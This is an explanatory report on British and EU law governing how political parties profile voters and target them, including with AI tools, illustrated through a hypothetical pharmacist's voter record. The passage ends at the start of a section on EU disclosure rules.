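When the party gets Farah's data from somebody else, it must also tell her who holds the data, where it came from, what it is for and what rights she has. It must do this within a month, or when it first contacts her if that is sooner. The party is exempt if informing people would take disproportionate effort, and the ICO accepts that this may sometimes apply to a register of millions. The exemption is much harder to use when the party is posting Farah a leaflet anyway, since the leaflet could carry the notice.

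A party that buys data from a broker has to check how the broker collected it and what the broker told people at the time. The ICO thinks buying a voter's phone number or email address is usually unfair unless the voter agreed to it and the consent wording named the party. Wording such as "selected third parties" is not specific enough.

Emma's Diary, a service giving advice to pregnant women and new parents, supplied data on more than a million people to Experian for Labour's use in the 2017 election. Labour used it to write to mothers in marginal seats about children's centres. The ICO fined the company behind Emma's Diary £140,000 in 2018 because it had not told people that a political party might get their data.

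In 2020 the ICO ordered Experian to change how it informed people about its marketing data. A tribunal overturned most of that order in 2023, and the ICO lost its appeal in 2024. These rulings make it less likely that somebody like Farah will get a letter from the company that estimated her income.

Before starting, the party needs a data protection impact assessment, a written study of how the project could harm people and how to reduce the risk. The law requires one where the risk is likely to be high. Farah's segment meets several of the ICO's triggers, because the party is profiling people on a large scale, combining data from different sources and handling political opinions in bulk. The language model may also count as innovative technology.

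### The label beside her name

A prediction is personal data if the party attaches it to an identifiable person. The ICO compares two parties that both estimate support from the characteristics of a polling district. One keeps a single estimate for the whole district, which is not personal data. The other attaches scores to the names and addresses on the electoral register, and those scores are personal data even if they are wrong.

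"62% likely to support us" and "Stretched Homeowner" become Farah's personal data when the party writes them beside her name. The score is also special category data because it concerns her political opinions. The UK GDPR prohibits the party from using such data unless it meets one of a short list of conditions and also has an ordinary lawful basis.

Registered parties have a condition of their own, in Schedule 1, paragraph 22 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018). It lets them use data "revealing political opinions" where this is necessary for their political activities, such as campaigning, fundraising and surveys. It has several limits:

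- Only organisations on the register of political parties can use it. An independent candidate or a campaign group like Vote Leave would need Farah's explicit consent to hold the same score.
- The party cannot use it if the processing is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress.
- Farah can end it by writing to the party and giving it a reasonable time to stop.
- The party must have a policy document explaining how it complies.

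The legal condition that lets parties process data on political opinions covers no other sensitive data. Suppose a party's software guesses from the name Farah that a voter is Muslim, and the party wants to send her an Eid card. The ICO considers an almost identical case in *Special category data* and concludes that the party should not send the card without explicit consent, meaning an express statement from her that she agrees. The same rule applies to the ethnicity estimates that the 2020 audits found in Conservative records.

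A party should not be able to rely on this condition to use Farah's religion by arguing that religion helps to predict votes and so "reveals" political opinions. The condition lifts the ban on using political opinions, and a record of her religion would still be religious data, whatever else the party inferred from it. The ICO also doubts that a party could show any need to target messages by ethnicity or religion.

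The rules are looser for people a party already knows. A non-profit body with a political aim can use special category data about its members, former members and regular contacts, provided it has safeguards and does not pass the data on without consent. Farah has had no contact with the party, so the party cannot rely on this rule to use her data.

### When a guess about politics counts

The ICO's test depends on what an organisation is trying to do. If it sets out to infer someone's politics, the result is special category data, however unsure the organisation is. The key question in the ICO's wider guidance, as quoted in an article on the legal news site JD Supra, is whether an organisation uses the inference to influence its activities "in any way". A surname associated with a religion is therefore not always special category data, but it becomes so when a party uses it to sort an address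 book by religion.

Applying this test to the rest of Farah's record gives some clear answers and some doubtful ones.

| Entry in her record | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Voted in 2024 (from the marked register) | Personal data, but not a political opinion |
| Reads the *Daily Mail*, kept only to choose where to advertise | Probably not a political opinion |
| Reads the *Daily Mail*, used to predict her vote | Probably a political opinion |
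| 62% likely to support the party | Political opinion |
| "Stretched Homeowner", where the party formed the segment by finances alone | Doubtful |
| "Stretched Homeowner", where the party formed the segment from political views | Political opinion |

The same label can therefore have a different legal status depending on how an analyst built the segment it describes. A party cannot avoid the rule by giving a political segment a neutral name.

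Language models make these guesses much easier to produce. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, without training them for the task, to judge from people's posts whether the writers leaned Republican or Democratic, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The posts came from 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users who were popular in one of two partisan forums. The researchers removed posts from those two forums.

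They scored the results with the F1 measure, on which random guessing would get about 0.5 in this test. GPT-4o scored 0.61 when it used all of a Reddit user's comments in one non-political forum. The score rose to 0.80 when the researchers combined the guesses for each person and counted only those the model was most confident about. On Debate.org, the equivalent figure was 0.69 for non-political debates and about 0.75 for political ones.

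Some subjects revealed more about people than others. Debates about religion scored 0.74, close to openly political ones, while sport, music, fashion and films scored lower. The model's confidence was also higher when a post mentioned Tesla or Taylor Swift.

These people were unusually open about their politics, and guessing which of two American parties someone supports is easier than guessing among the five or more that compete in much of Britain. Suppose 200 of a town's 1,000 adults support a party, and a model correctly classifies 80% of them and 80% of everyone else. It flags 160 supporters and 160 non-supporters, so half of its flags are wrong. In law, all 320 people now have a political opinion on file, and Farah can object to hers whether it is right or wrong.

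A party also cannot assume it is free to use public posts. It becomes the controller of any data it collects, and the ICO considers blanket collection of social media data probably unfair.

The law is harder to apply to a chatbot. If Farah texts one about bus fares, the model may infer her politics from her wording and adjust its argument, even if nobody has asked it to classify her or stored the result. The ICO's test fits an instruction to "work out how she votes", but it is less clear how it applies to a guess that exists only inside the model while it produces a reply. An access request would not reveal such a guess. A cautious party would assume that the rules apply if it had told the bot to adapt to each voter's views.

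### Why the persona may fall outside the law

The persona of "Stretched Homeowners" describes what a typical member earns, worries about and thinks of the government. If the party built it from overall survey percentages, it resembles the ICO's example of a polling district, because it relates to a group and identifies nobody. Farah would then have no right to see it, correct it or object to it, even if it misrepresented her.

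An AI-built voter group can still involve personal data. The survey answers behind a persona are personal data as long as anyone can link them to the people who gave them. A digital twin is personal data if someone could work out whom it copies. Very small segments have the same problem, since a persona of the only three pharmacists in a village reveals something about each of them. For similar reasons, the ICO advises campaigners who make inferences about areas to use as large an area as possible.

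A persona's answers are most likely to become personal data when staff write them back into the voter file. Suppose the persona says it would never forgive a rise in parking charges, and someone marks all 40,000 members of the segment as "angry about parking". The party has created 40,000 new pieces of personal data, including one about Farah, who cycles to work. She now has rights over that label that she did not have when the opinion was attributed only to the persona.

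To stay within the law at this stage, a party could use the persona only to draft messages and keep it separate from the voter file. It would still need the segment label to decide who gets the messages.

### The leaflet, and other ways to reach her

A leaflet addressed to Farah is direct marketing, which in British law includes promoting a party's aims as well as selling goods. She can object at any time, in writing or verbally on the doorstep, and the party has no grounds to refuse. It must stop marketing to her and stop any profiling connected with the marketing, including scoring her for that purpose.

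Her right is weaker if the party uses her data only to build a model and never intends to contact her, because the party can then keep using the data if it has a compelling reason that outweighs her interests.

After a voter objects, the party should usually keep just enough information to recognise her name and leave her out. If it deleted her record completely, her name would return with the next copy of the electoral register.

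| Method | Does the party need her consent first? | Can she stop it under these laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet to every house, with no name | No | No |
| Free election address, which candidates can post to each voter | No | No |
| Letter or visit aimed at her by name | No | Yes |
| Live phone call | Only if her number is on the Telephone Preference Service, a national opt-out list | Yes |
| Recorded or automated call | Yes | Yes |
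| Email, text or direct message | Yes | Yes |

A party cannot avoid these rules by addressing a letter "To the occupier" if it chose the house because of what it knows about Farah.

Consent to receive texts must name the sender, and a campaign cannot avoid this rule by asking supporters to forward a message to their friends. The group that texted 1.1 million Wisconsin voters in 2026 would have broken British law unless those voters had agreed beforehand to receive its texts. This rule may explain why British campaigns have used AI more to write letters than to hold conversations.

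Automated calls have the strictest rules. The ICO has taken action against several parties over them, including the Scottish National Party (SNP), which played voters a recorded message from the actor Sean Connery in 2005. The SNP argued that the rules covered only commercial marketing, but a tribunal rejected this argument in 2006. PECR defines automated calls as those that transmit sounds other than live speech, so a conversation with an AI voice would almost certainly need the same consent as a recorded message.

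The content of a message matters too, since every use of personal data must be fair. In *Profiling in political campaigning*, the ICO considers it likely to be unfair for a group to score people on how anxious they are about crime and then send the most anxious ones frightening messages about knives. Tailoring adverts to personality, as Simchon and colleagues did in their experiments, would need careful justification under the same principle.

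### The online advert

The party could upload a scrambled list of email addresses, as the three largest parties did with Facebook. The ICO points out in *Political campaigning in the online world* that scrambling does not make the addresses anonymous. Before uploading the list, the party must tell people prominently that it will use their email addresses to find them on social media. Farah never gave the party her address, and buying it would probably be unfair, so the party probably could not lawfully include her.

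The party can still reach Farah through a lookalike audience, if she resembles the supporters on a list it uploads. The party may never learn that she was in the audience, but the ICO treats it as jointly responsible with the platform because it started the process and supplied the original list. The party must be satisfied that the platform has told people like Farah what is happening.

If her own browsing helped to put her in that audience, the party must also comply with PECR, which requires consent before it uses cookies or tracking pixels (tiny pieces of code that send a record of a visit to another company) for advertising. It cannot rely on "democratic engagement" or legitimate interests instead. An advert placed beside an article on mortgages because of the article's subject may use no personal data, and could reach many of the same homeowners.

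### What the 2025 Act changed

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose data-protection provisions are now all in force, rewrote the rules on automated decisions. Article 22 of the UK GDPR used to restrict decisions made by a computer alone that had a legal or "similarly significant" effect on a person. These decisions needed the person's explicit consent unless a contract required them or a law authorised them.

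The ICO thought the old rule seldom affected campaigns. It accepted that much targeting is fully automated, but said a political message would rarely affect someone seriously enough for the rule to apply, even if it changed their vote. The exceptions might be campaigns that exploited a vulnerability, acted on people's minds without their awareness or in effect deprived them of their vote.

The new Act keeps the strict rule only for significant decisions that rely at least partly on special category data. An organisation may make other significant decisions automatically if it tells the people affected and lets them challenge the decision and ask for human review. The Act counts a decision as fully automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so 40,000 segment labels that a staff member approved with one click would probably still count as fully automated.

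Very little changes for Farah, because the party's decision about her uses a guess at her politics. The change would affect a campaign that used only age and past turnout to pick people for messages meant to discourage them from voting. That campaign would previously have needed their explicit consent, but the automated-decision rule would now require it only to notify them and let them challenge the decision. The messages would still probably be unfair and might break election law.

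The Act raised the maximum fine under PECR from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same as under the UK GDPR. It also let charities message people who have supported them or shown interest, without asking for consent. The charity rule took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Ethical Marketing News' *Charities given new flexibility to contact supporters under data law change*. Parties did not get the same freedom, so attending a party's event does not count as agreeing to its emails.

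Parties nearly gained much more freedom to use voters' data under the previous Conservative government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. It would have made democratic engagement a "recognised legitimate interest", which a party could rely on without weighing it against the voter's interests. It would also have let ministers exempt political messages from direct marketing rules. Mariano delli Santi of Open Rights Group objected to both plans in *The Impact of the DPDI Bill on Data Use for Political Purposes* (2024), arguing that together they would have let parties profile and contact far more people without consent.

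The bill fell when Parliament closed for the 2024 general election. The Labour government's 2025 Act revived much of it but left out both of these provisions. It did keep a list of recognised interests, such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people, and ministers can add to it by regulations if they meet certain tests. This is a weaker safeguard than requiring a new Act, since the Commons last rejected such regulations in 1979, as delli Santi notes.

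The ICO's campaigning guidance is partly out of date, as its profiling page still describes the old Article 22. The guidance is under review, according to *Political Campaigning and GDPR*, a guide by the compliance company GDPRLocal that was updated in October 2026.

### The regulator's advice and its critics

Before the May 2026 elections, the ICO published *The local elections and my personal data* (2026), which told voters how parties should handle their information. Parties should explain clearly from the start how they use people's information and whether they are profiling them, and give them a chance to object. They should also tell people when they use personal data to target them with social media adverts. If someone signs a party's petition about a bus route, the party should not normally reuse their details for its election campaign. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner,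 wrote to the parties to remind them of their duties.

This advice leaves it to the voter to act. Farah can object only if she knows the party has profiled her, and the party's notice may be on a website she has never visited.

Open Rights Group raised a more basic objection when the guidance first came out. In *Blindspots in new guidance on use of data in campaigning*, it welcomed the clear rules on emails and cookies but argued that the ICO contradicted itself on profiling. The ICO says that people often neither expect nor understand political profiling, and that a party relying on legitimate interests must consider what people expect. Open Rights Group concluded that parties would almost always fail the legitimate interests test and would therefore need consent, and that the ICO should have said so.

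The argument is persuasive for someone like Farah, who has had no contact with the party that scores her. It is weaker for a voter who told a canvasser her views and heard how the party would use them. The party condition is another obstacle, since Parliament wrote paragraph 22 so that parties could use political opinions without asking first. An opt-in system would probably require a change in the law, or a court ruling that scoring strangers is not "necessary". The ICO accepts profiling if it is fair, transparent and lawful, which leaves most of the difficult judgements to the parties.

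### Enforcement

The ICO's penalties over campaigning have mostly been for unwanted messages, not profiling. In 2019, for example, it fined Vote Leave £40,000 for sending almost 200,000 texts without being able to prove consent. According to ITPro's *ICO warns politicians against misusing data in 2019 election*, the ICO warned parties before that year's general election to keep proper records of consent and identify their legal grounds for using data on ethnicity and political opinions.

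In November 2025, a group of campaigners, academics and lawyers asked the chair of a Commons committee for an inquiry into what they called a "collapse in enforcement activity" at the ICO. The regulator's decision not to formally investigate a Ministry of Defence data breach prompted their letter, which appears in Statewatch's *Inquiry needed over lack of enforcement* (2025) and concerns the ICO's work in general.

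In March 2026, Open Rights Group complained about something closer to voter profiling. Reform UK was running a competition to win a year's energy bills, and entrants had to reveal their voting preferences. In *ICO must investigate Reform 'competition' for data protection breaches*, the group said that the party had not been open about how it would use the answers. Whether or not it was lawful, the competition was a cheap way to ask people about their politics instead of guessing.

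Voters can also go to court. During the 2024 election, the Good Law Project, a campaigning legal organisation, offered an online tool that sent parties one message containing an access request, an objection and the written notice that ends the party condition. More than 11,600 people used it, and 1,746 of them wrote to Reform UK. In *Good Law Project Ltd v Reform UK Party Ltd*, Mr Justice Murray (2026) records that the party missed the one-month deadline and replied only in October, after a lawyer's letter.

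The reply told everyone, "We have found no record of you in our systems", apart from the message they had sent. It added that data from the electoral roll was exempt from access requests. That is hard to reconcile with the ICO's guidance, under which a party's right to use the roll does not exempt it from data-protection law.

The Good Law Project is seeking the data and compensation for 51 of these voters, and Reform disputes the organisation's right to represent them. Each of the 51 had to authorise the claim, because the government chose not to adopt the optional part of the GDPR that lets organisations act without the affected people's authorisation.

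## British election law and the Representation of the People Bill

Election law governs the material a party sends to Farah Bennett, the hypothetical pharmacist, and the money it spends, while data-protection law limits what it can keep in its file on her. Suppose the party pays £30,000 for an online advert about the cost of living and makes ten versions for ten voter segments. "Stretched Homeowners" like Farah see a version about mortgages, young renters see one about rents and pensioners see one about heating bills.

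### What the current rules reveal

Since November 2023, the Elections Act 2022 has required digital campaign material to carry an imprint with the name and address of its promoter, the person or organisation that had it published. The rule covers any paid advert meant to increase or reduce support for a party or candidate. It also covers unpaid posts by parties, candidates and registered campaign groups, but not those by private individuals.

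All ten versions of the cost-of-living advert would carry the same imprint. Farah could learn from it that the party sent the advert, but not that nine other versions exist, or that she got this one because a supplier estimated the size of her mortgage.

A voter might not be able to read the imprint. The Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Imprints* (2026) reports a study of material from the 2024 general election. Some form of imprint appeared on 68.9% of the items that needed one, but only 5.7% of items met all the Electoral Commission's requirements that the imprint be part of the material, visible and legible. Half of the imprints were a click away from the advert, and 37.7% were illegible, mostly because the text was tiny. Even an imprint that meets every requirement may tell voters little if the promoter is an unfamiliar group with a neutral name. The society cites experiments in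 which partisan messages from an apparently non-partisan source had an advantage over messages with a party's badge. The advantage was smaller when the comparison message had only an imprint, which suggests that imprints alert readers less than party logos do.

Spending limits also apply. In 2024 a party could spend £54,010 for each seat it contested, or just over £34 million if it stood in all 632 seats in Great Britain. Each candidate had a separate limit, which was £17,390 in an urban seat with 75,000 voters. An advert that promotes a named candidate counts towards the candidate's limit, while one that promotes only the party generally counts towards the national limit. The party could therefore aim all ten versions at Farah's marginal seat without using any of its candidate's allowance.

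These limits used to have the unintended effect of discouraging tailored messages. If a designer charged a candidate £500 for each version, ten versions would use up more than a quarter of the £17,390. An AI tool makes the extra versions for almost nothing, so the limits no longer restrict how many different messages a campaign sends. They still restrict how many people it reaches, because printing, postage and advertising space cost as much as before.

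Parties must also report their spending, and a large party has six months after a general election to submit its return. The return would show the £30,000 as advertising but need not break it down by segment. The cost of building the segments is harder to find. Staff pay does not count as a party's campaign spending, so an in-house analyst's work would not appear. A party that bought access to AI personas would probably list the cost under market research.

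Paid political adverts are illegal on British television and radio. Parties get free election broadcasts instead, and everybody watching the channel sees the same one. But a party can pay to run the same film on YouTube and show different versions to different people. The ban therefore doesn't cover targeted online adverts, which are harder for opponents to see and answer than the broadcast adverts it prohibits.

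No British regulator checks whether political adverts are true. Full Fact's *Regulate political advertising and ensure effective oversight* explains that the Advertising Standards Authority, which judges commercial adverts, does not cover non-broadcast political ones. A few narrow kinds of deception are illegal, including making false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct and deceiving people about how an election is run. The Labour MP Phil Woolas lost his seat in 2010 for the first of these offences. But if Farah's version promised help with mortgages that the party could not afford, or contradicted the version for renters, no regulator could rule on it.

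### What the Bill would change

The government introduced the Representation of the People Bill on 12 February 2026. Campaign groups that spend too little to register with the Electoral Commission, generally less than £10,000, can currently post unpaid campaign material online without saying who they are. The Bill's main change to imprint rules would require these groups to add an imprint, as Scottish law already does for Scottish elections.

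Individuals would remain exempt so that they can post their own opinions freely. If one person ran the account that posted street interviews with invented voters before the May 2026 elections, those unpaid posts would still not need an imprint.

According to the UK Government's policy paper *Imprints* (2026), the Commission would also become the main enforcer of all the imprint rules. It currently shares enforcement with the police, and would gain power over offences by candidates and local campaign groups. These offences often go unpunished because prosecutors consider a criminal trial excessive.

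Ministers intend to raise the maximum fine from £20,000 to £500,000 per offence through secondary legislation rather than in the Bill itself. The UK Government's *Electoral Commission* (2026) calls the current maximum a "cost of doing business" for larger parties. For a party that spends £34 million on its campaign, £20,000 is about 0.06% of that spending and £500,000 is about 1.5%.

The Bill's most useful change for policing voter targeting may be a power for the Electoral Commission to share evidence with other regulators, including the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). If an invoice in a spending return showed that a party had bought guesses about voters' religion, the Commission could alert the ICO, which would otherwise have to find out for itself.

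In July the government promised to go further and let the Commission demand information from any person or organisation without first opening a formal investigation. The Commission could then ask a platform or data supplier about the ten adverts while the campaign was still under way. But it could ask only for what it needs for its own work, which mostly concerns money and imprints, so it probably could not make the party explain why it put Farah in a particular segment.

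The Bill also protects the Commission from the parties it regulates. Since 2022 ministers have been able to issue a statement of strategy and policy that the Commission must take into account. Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) records that a Commons committee added a clause on 16 April to remove that power. Baroness Finn has given notice that she will oppose the clause in the Lords, according to Unlock Democracy's *Electoral Commission Independence in the House of Lords*.

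The Commons passed the Bill on 2 September, and the Lords gave it a second reading on 14 September. That debate lasted over five hours, according to Harrison (2026) in *The Representation of the People Bill reaches the Lords*. In early December the Bill was at committee stage in the Lords, where peers examine it line by line. It still needed a report stage and third reading there, and the Commons would then have to consider any changes.

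Kambo (2026), in *Loose ends*, reported in late November that the government had just tabled another 180 amendments to the bill, for a total of almost 300. The Commission's chief executive told MPs that time to train parties and volunteers in the new rules was "tight".

### Campaigning to 16- and 17-year-olds

The Bill would lower the voting age from 18 to 16 for UK general elections, English local elections and police and crime commissioner elections. People aged 16 and 17 can already vote in Scottish and Welsh parliamentary and council elections. The Electoral Commission (2026) expects the change to give about 1.7 million more people the vote, an average of about 2,600 in each of the 650 constituencies.

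UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes proposals from peers to keep the voting age at 18, set it at 17 or hold a referendum before lowering it. These are unlikely to succeed, because Labour promised votes at 16 in its 2024 manifesto and by convention the Lords do not block manifesto commitments.

The Bill would let young people register from the age of 14, so that their names are ready when they turn 16. Clause 7 bars officials from sharing the registration details of anyone under 16, and clause 8 allows five exceptions, including disclosure that registration itself requires, according to Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026). These clauses should largely prevent parties from using the register to build files on 14- and 15-year-olds.

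A government amendment in the Lords would start collecting the details earlier by adding a question to the annual canvass in England, in which councils check who lives at each address. The question would ask for the name, birth date and nationality of every 14- and 15-year-old in the home. Officials would not be allowed to knock on doors to get this information.

Parties will know very little about 16-year-olds, who have no record of voting in general elections. Much of the data parties buy describes households, so if Farah has a 16-year-old son, a party is likely to guess his politics from her mortgage and put him among the "Stretched Homeowners".

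Campaigns will not learn much about the newly eligible voters from surveys. These voters would be about 3% of the electorate, so a normal poll of 2,000 people would include about 60 of them, too few to divide into segments. A campaign might use AI personas instead, but they would be based on less real data for this group than for any other. Ipsos's persona of a 19-year-old was already a stereotype.

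The law gives children, meaning anyone under 18, some extra protection. Under the UK GDPR, they need specific protection when organisations use their data for marketing or to build profiles. Online services that children are likely to use should also switch profiling off by default under the ICO's Children's Code. But the code does not cover leaflets or canvassing, and the special condition that lets registered parties hold data on political opinions has no minimum age.

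Under a complete ban on profiling 16- and 17-year-olds, parties could not identify these new voters and might write only to their parents. A narrower rule could let parties use a new voter's name, address and age, but not inferred opinions or household finances. A name, address and age are enough to send a letter about registering to vote or the party's plans for colleges.

### Foreign adverts and who paid

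Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant, reviewed foreign financial influence on British politics for the government and reported in March 2026. *The Rycroft Review* points out that election law does not explicitly stop people abroad from buying adverts aimed at British voters. Someone overseas who is not on the electoral register can spend up to £700 during the regulated period before an election, and there is no limit outside that period.

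Parliament set the £700 figure at a level that seemed too low to matter. At an assumed price of £10 per thousand views, £700 buys 70,000 views, about one for each voter in a constituency. The money reaches more people if AI writes the adverts, because the buyer can spend all of it on views.

Rycroft recommended banning foreign-funded adverts outright and requiring advertisers to name the funder in the imprint. At present a group can promote an advert in its own name without disclosing that a company or wealthy donor paid for it. He also wanted influencers paid to promote political views to disclose the payment in an imprint, and asked ministers to reconsider a definition of campaign material based on the assumption that an election is under way.

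The government said it accepted all of Rycroft's recommendations, but it postponed these. In its formal reply in July, *The Rycroft Review* (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2026), it agreed with the aim of banning foreign adverts but warned that new rules in the European Union and Canada had made major platforms less willing to carry any political adverts. It promised proposals "in due course". It accepted the changes to imprints in principle and said it might make them through secondary legislation where possible.

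The worry about platforms is reasonable for a ban on foreign adverts, because a platform would have to check where each buyer's money came from. It is a much weaker reason to delay requiring imprints to name the payer, because that duty would fall on the campaigner, who already has to write an imprint and knows who paid. The government's other reason, the burden on small campaign groups, is also not very convincing, since adding one line of text takes little work.

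Even if all ten versions of the cost-of-living advert named the payer, voters would not learn how the party chose them to see it.

### A public library of adverts

People could compare the ten versions in an advert library, a searchable public record of political adverts, their cost and their audience. Some companies run one voluntarily. Who Targets Me, a British group that tracks online political adverts, describes in *The Representation of the People Bill, the Rycroft Review and the future* how much these libraries differ.

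| Company | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | A searchable library with many adverts and data on spending and targeting |
| Google (including YouTube) | Fewer adverts and advertisers, and poor search |
| Snap | A basic spreadsheet |
| TikTok | Nothing, because it does not accept political adverts |
| Most other services that sell digital adverts | Usually nothing |

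A journalist could probably find all ten versions if the party ran them only on Facebook, but if it spread them across several services, perhaps nobody outside the party would ever see the full set.

Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to create a "Repository of Online Political Advertising". The Electoral Commission, the ICO and Ofcom would together decide what it must contain. When MPs raised foreign interference at the Bill's second reading in March, the minister, Samantha Dixon, said the government was leaving room to respond to Rycroft's review (Parallel Parliament's *All 7 Samantha Dixon contributions to the Representation of the People Bill*). Rycroft later said in his report that advert libraries were strictly outside his remit, but he thought they would be valuable and suggested that the government bring the companies together to agree a common approach. Who Targets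 Me doubts that this would work, because the companies have failed to agree common standards despite years of discussion, and supports Darlington's plan to legislate.

The government did not take up the amendment, and the Bill appears to have left the Commons without a library.

Full Fact's *Create a comprehensive, centralised public library of political adverts* sets out a more detailed proposal. Large platforms and search engines would have to submit each political advert within 72 hours, with details of who paid for it, who controls the payer, what it cost, whom it targeted and how. Ofcom would run the library, and the National Archives would keep the adverts permanently. Full Fact notes that five official or parliamentary bodies have called for some kind of advert library since 2018.

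This would expose contradictory promises, because reporters and rival parties could read all ten versions together. It would have three gaps:

- **Timing.** Polls close at 10pm on a Thursday. An advert launched after 10pm on the Monday before could lawfully stay out of the library until voting had finished.
- **Uploaded lists.** If the party sends a platform a list of voters, the platform knows that it used a list but not that everyone on it is a "Stretched Homeowner". The library would have to make the party describe how it built the list.
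- **Other channels.** The ten versions could go out as addressed leaflets, which no online library would record. A chatbot that adapts its argument to each voter has no fixed text to submit.

The uploaded list matters most for targeting. Unless the party describes that list, the library would show what different groups saw but often not why the party chose those groups.

Who Targets Me suggests six principles for a system that platforms could accept:

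1. Every political advert should be traceable to an accountable person or organisation in Britain.
2. All platforms should report the same data on content, spending and targeting.
3. They should publish it within 24 to 72 hours.
4. Researchers, journalists and civil society should have open access.
5. Other computer programs should be able to read the data directly, so that people do not have to search each company's website.
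6. One regulator should enforce the rules, with realistic penalties and plenty of opportunity to comply first.

The group warns that platforms will probably stop running political adverts if the government asks for too much, as Google did in Canada and Brazil and both Google and Meta did in the EU. It thinks voters would be worse off without these adverts, because the platforms' own algorithms would then decide which parties people see. A new party with few followers would lose its quickest way to reach strangers, while a famous politician would be little affected.

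Full Fact would require platforms to report their political adverts as a condition of selling any commercial advertising in Britain. This would strongly penalise a platform that hid its political adverts, but a platform could still refuse to carry them, because it would then have nothing to report.

### Extending the broadcasting ban

Amendment 223, proposed by Lord Doyle, a non-affiliated peer, would extend the ban on political adverts to online video and audio, which is close to the outcome that Who Targets Me fears. UK Parliament's *Lord Doyle's amendment, After Clause 73* says that a service "must not include, insert, display or cause to be played a political advertisement" for users in the United Kingdom. Ofcom would enforce the ban. Baroness Royall, a Labour peer, and Lord Lansley, a Conservative, are sponsors of the amendment.

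Doyle's explanatory note mentions YouTube and smart speakers, but the wording covers any internet service that lets people watch or listen to content. It could therefore cover Facebook and Instagram, perhaps including still-picture adverts there. All ten versions of the cost-of-living advert would probably become illegal on those services, although the party could still send them by post.

The amendment defines political adverts more narrowly than the broadcasting rule does. Its definition relies on the purposes in the Elections Act, which mostly concern parties, candidates and referendums, whereas broadcasters must also refuse adverts about causes. A campaign group could therefore still advertise against animal testing on YouTube.

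An online ban would face the same kind of legal challenge as the broadcasting ban, which the European Court of Human Rights upheld by only nine votes to eight in 2013, in a case brought by Animal Defenders International. The majority thought that television and radio were especially powerful, and gave weight to campaigners still being able to advertise in other media, including online. A ban that also covered online video would remove one of those alternatives. Supporters of an online ban could reply that YouTube now reaches people on the same television sets, and that the law treats identical films differently depending on how they are delivered.

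The amendment would be the most effective proposal against tailored video, but also the least selective, because it would ban an honest advert shown to everybody as well as contradictory adverts aimed at different groups. The House had not considered it by late November.

### Rules on truth and on AI content

Full Fact wants a compulsory code with minimum standards of honesty, accuracy and transparency for political adverts, including any AI-generated content. A committee with experts from existing regulators would enforce it. In a 2024 poll that the charity cites, 56% of people said they would trust political adverts more if they knew the adverts were regulated.

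Ministers prefer a code outside the Bill. Dixon told the Commons committee in April that the government was working on an updated code of conduct for campaigning with the Electoral Commission and the Speaker's Conference, a group of MPs who examined the abuse of candidates (Hansard). On misinformation, she said the Online Safety Act already requires platforms to remove illegal content. This does not address Full Fact's point, because misleading political adverts are usually legal.

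A truth regulator would have trouble with tailored adverts, though, because it would judge each version separately. Ten accurate but selective adverts could all pass and still leave ten groups with incompatible ideas of the party's plans. The regulator would also have to rule on disputed claims in the last days of a campaign, when a wrong decision could affect the result. Rycroft, writing about the online world in general, argued that free speech means tolerating "an uncomfortable level of noise" and some misinformation. A code would be easier to defend if it required parties to publish every version of an advert and left voters and opponents to judge the contents.

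Full Fact's other proposals for the Bill include new duties under the Online Safety Act, a public procedure for dealing with false information during an election and a requirement for platforms to support media literacy. The government has made the most progress on Full Fact's call for stronger investigative powers for the Electoral Commission, which Rycroft also recommended.

### Attempts to restrict targeting itself

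The AI proposals that peers debated on 30 November concerned fake recordings of politicians, not the selection of voters. New clause 37, proposed in the Commons committee, came closer to limiting targeting. It would have banned campaign material "promoted or published in a foreign language" during the period before an election (TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 37* (2026)). It defined a foreign language as the native language of a country outside the British Islands, other than English, so Welsh and Gaelic would still have been allowed.

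The clause would have stopped a party from making one promise in English and another in Urdu or Polish, which AI translation makes easy. But it would also have stopped parties from explaining their policies in other languages to citizens who read English poorly, and it would not have prevented contradictory promises in English. Publishing a translation beside each advert would address the same worry with much less harm to voters. The clause appears to have gone no further.

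Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, has proposed a separate bill that concerns AI personas more directly. The bill, *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, would ban making a digital twin of a person without their explicit consent. Her provisional definition covers electronic copies that simulate how someone thinks, including their values and preferences. She planned to introduce the bill in September 2026 under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech proposing a new law but seldom leads to legislation.

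Her ban would apply if a party built a copy of Farah from her data and tested the ten adverts on it. It would probably not cover a persona of "Stretched Homeowners", because that persona represents 40,000 people and does not copy any one of them.

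## The European Union's limits on targeted political advertising

British law lets a registered party guess how Farah Bennett votes and use the guess to choose her online adverts, provided it is open about this and she has not objected. In the European Union, the party would need her explicit consent to choose her adverts using any of her personal data, and it could not use a guess about her politics even with her consent. These limits come from *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), whose main rules have applied since 10 October 2025. They cover adverts shown in the EU. Suppose, then, that Farah lives in Dublin and an Irish party wants to run ten versions of a cost-of-living advert for ten voter segments.

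### What counts as a political advert

A message counts as political advertising if it is made by or for a party, candidate, elected politician or campaign organisation, unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else counts if it is "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of a law. A landlords' association that pays for adverts against a rent cap therefore has to follow the rules. The definition excludes personal opinions, official information on how to vote, and journalism that no outsider has paid for.

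The labelling rules apply only when somebody provides a service that people normally pay for, in money or in kind. A party that films a video and posts it on its own page, without paying to promote it, does not have to label it. The European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), a consultation draft, contrasts this with influencers who must label their posts about a planned law because they received an all-expenses trip to Brussels in return.

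The rules do not control what adverts claim, so a false advert can comply. In the three months before an election, only EU citizens, foreign residents who can vote in it, and EU organisations free of foreign control can buy adverts about it. Rycroft proposed a similar ban on foreign buyers for Britain.

### What each advert must disclose

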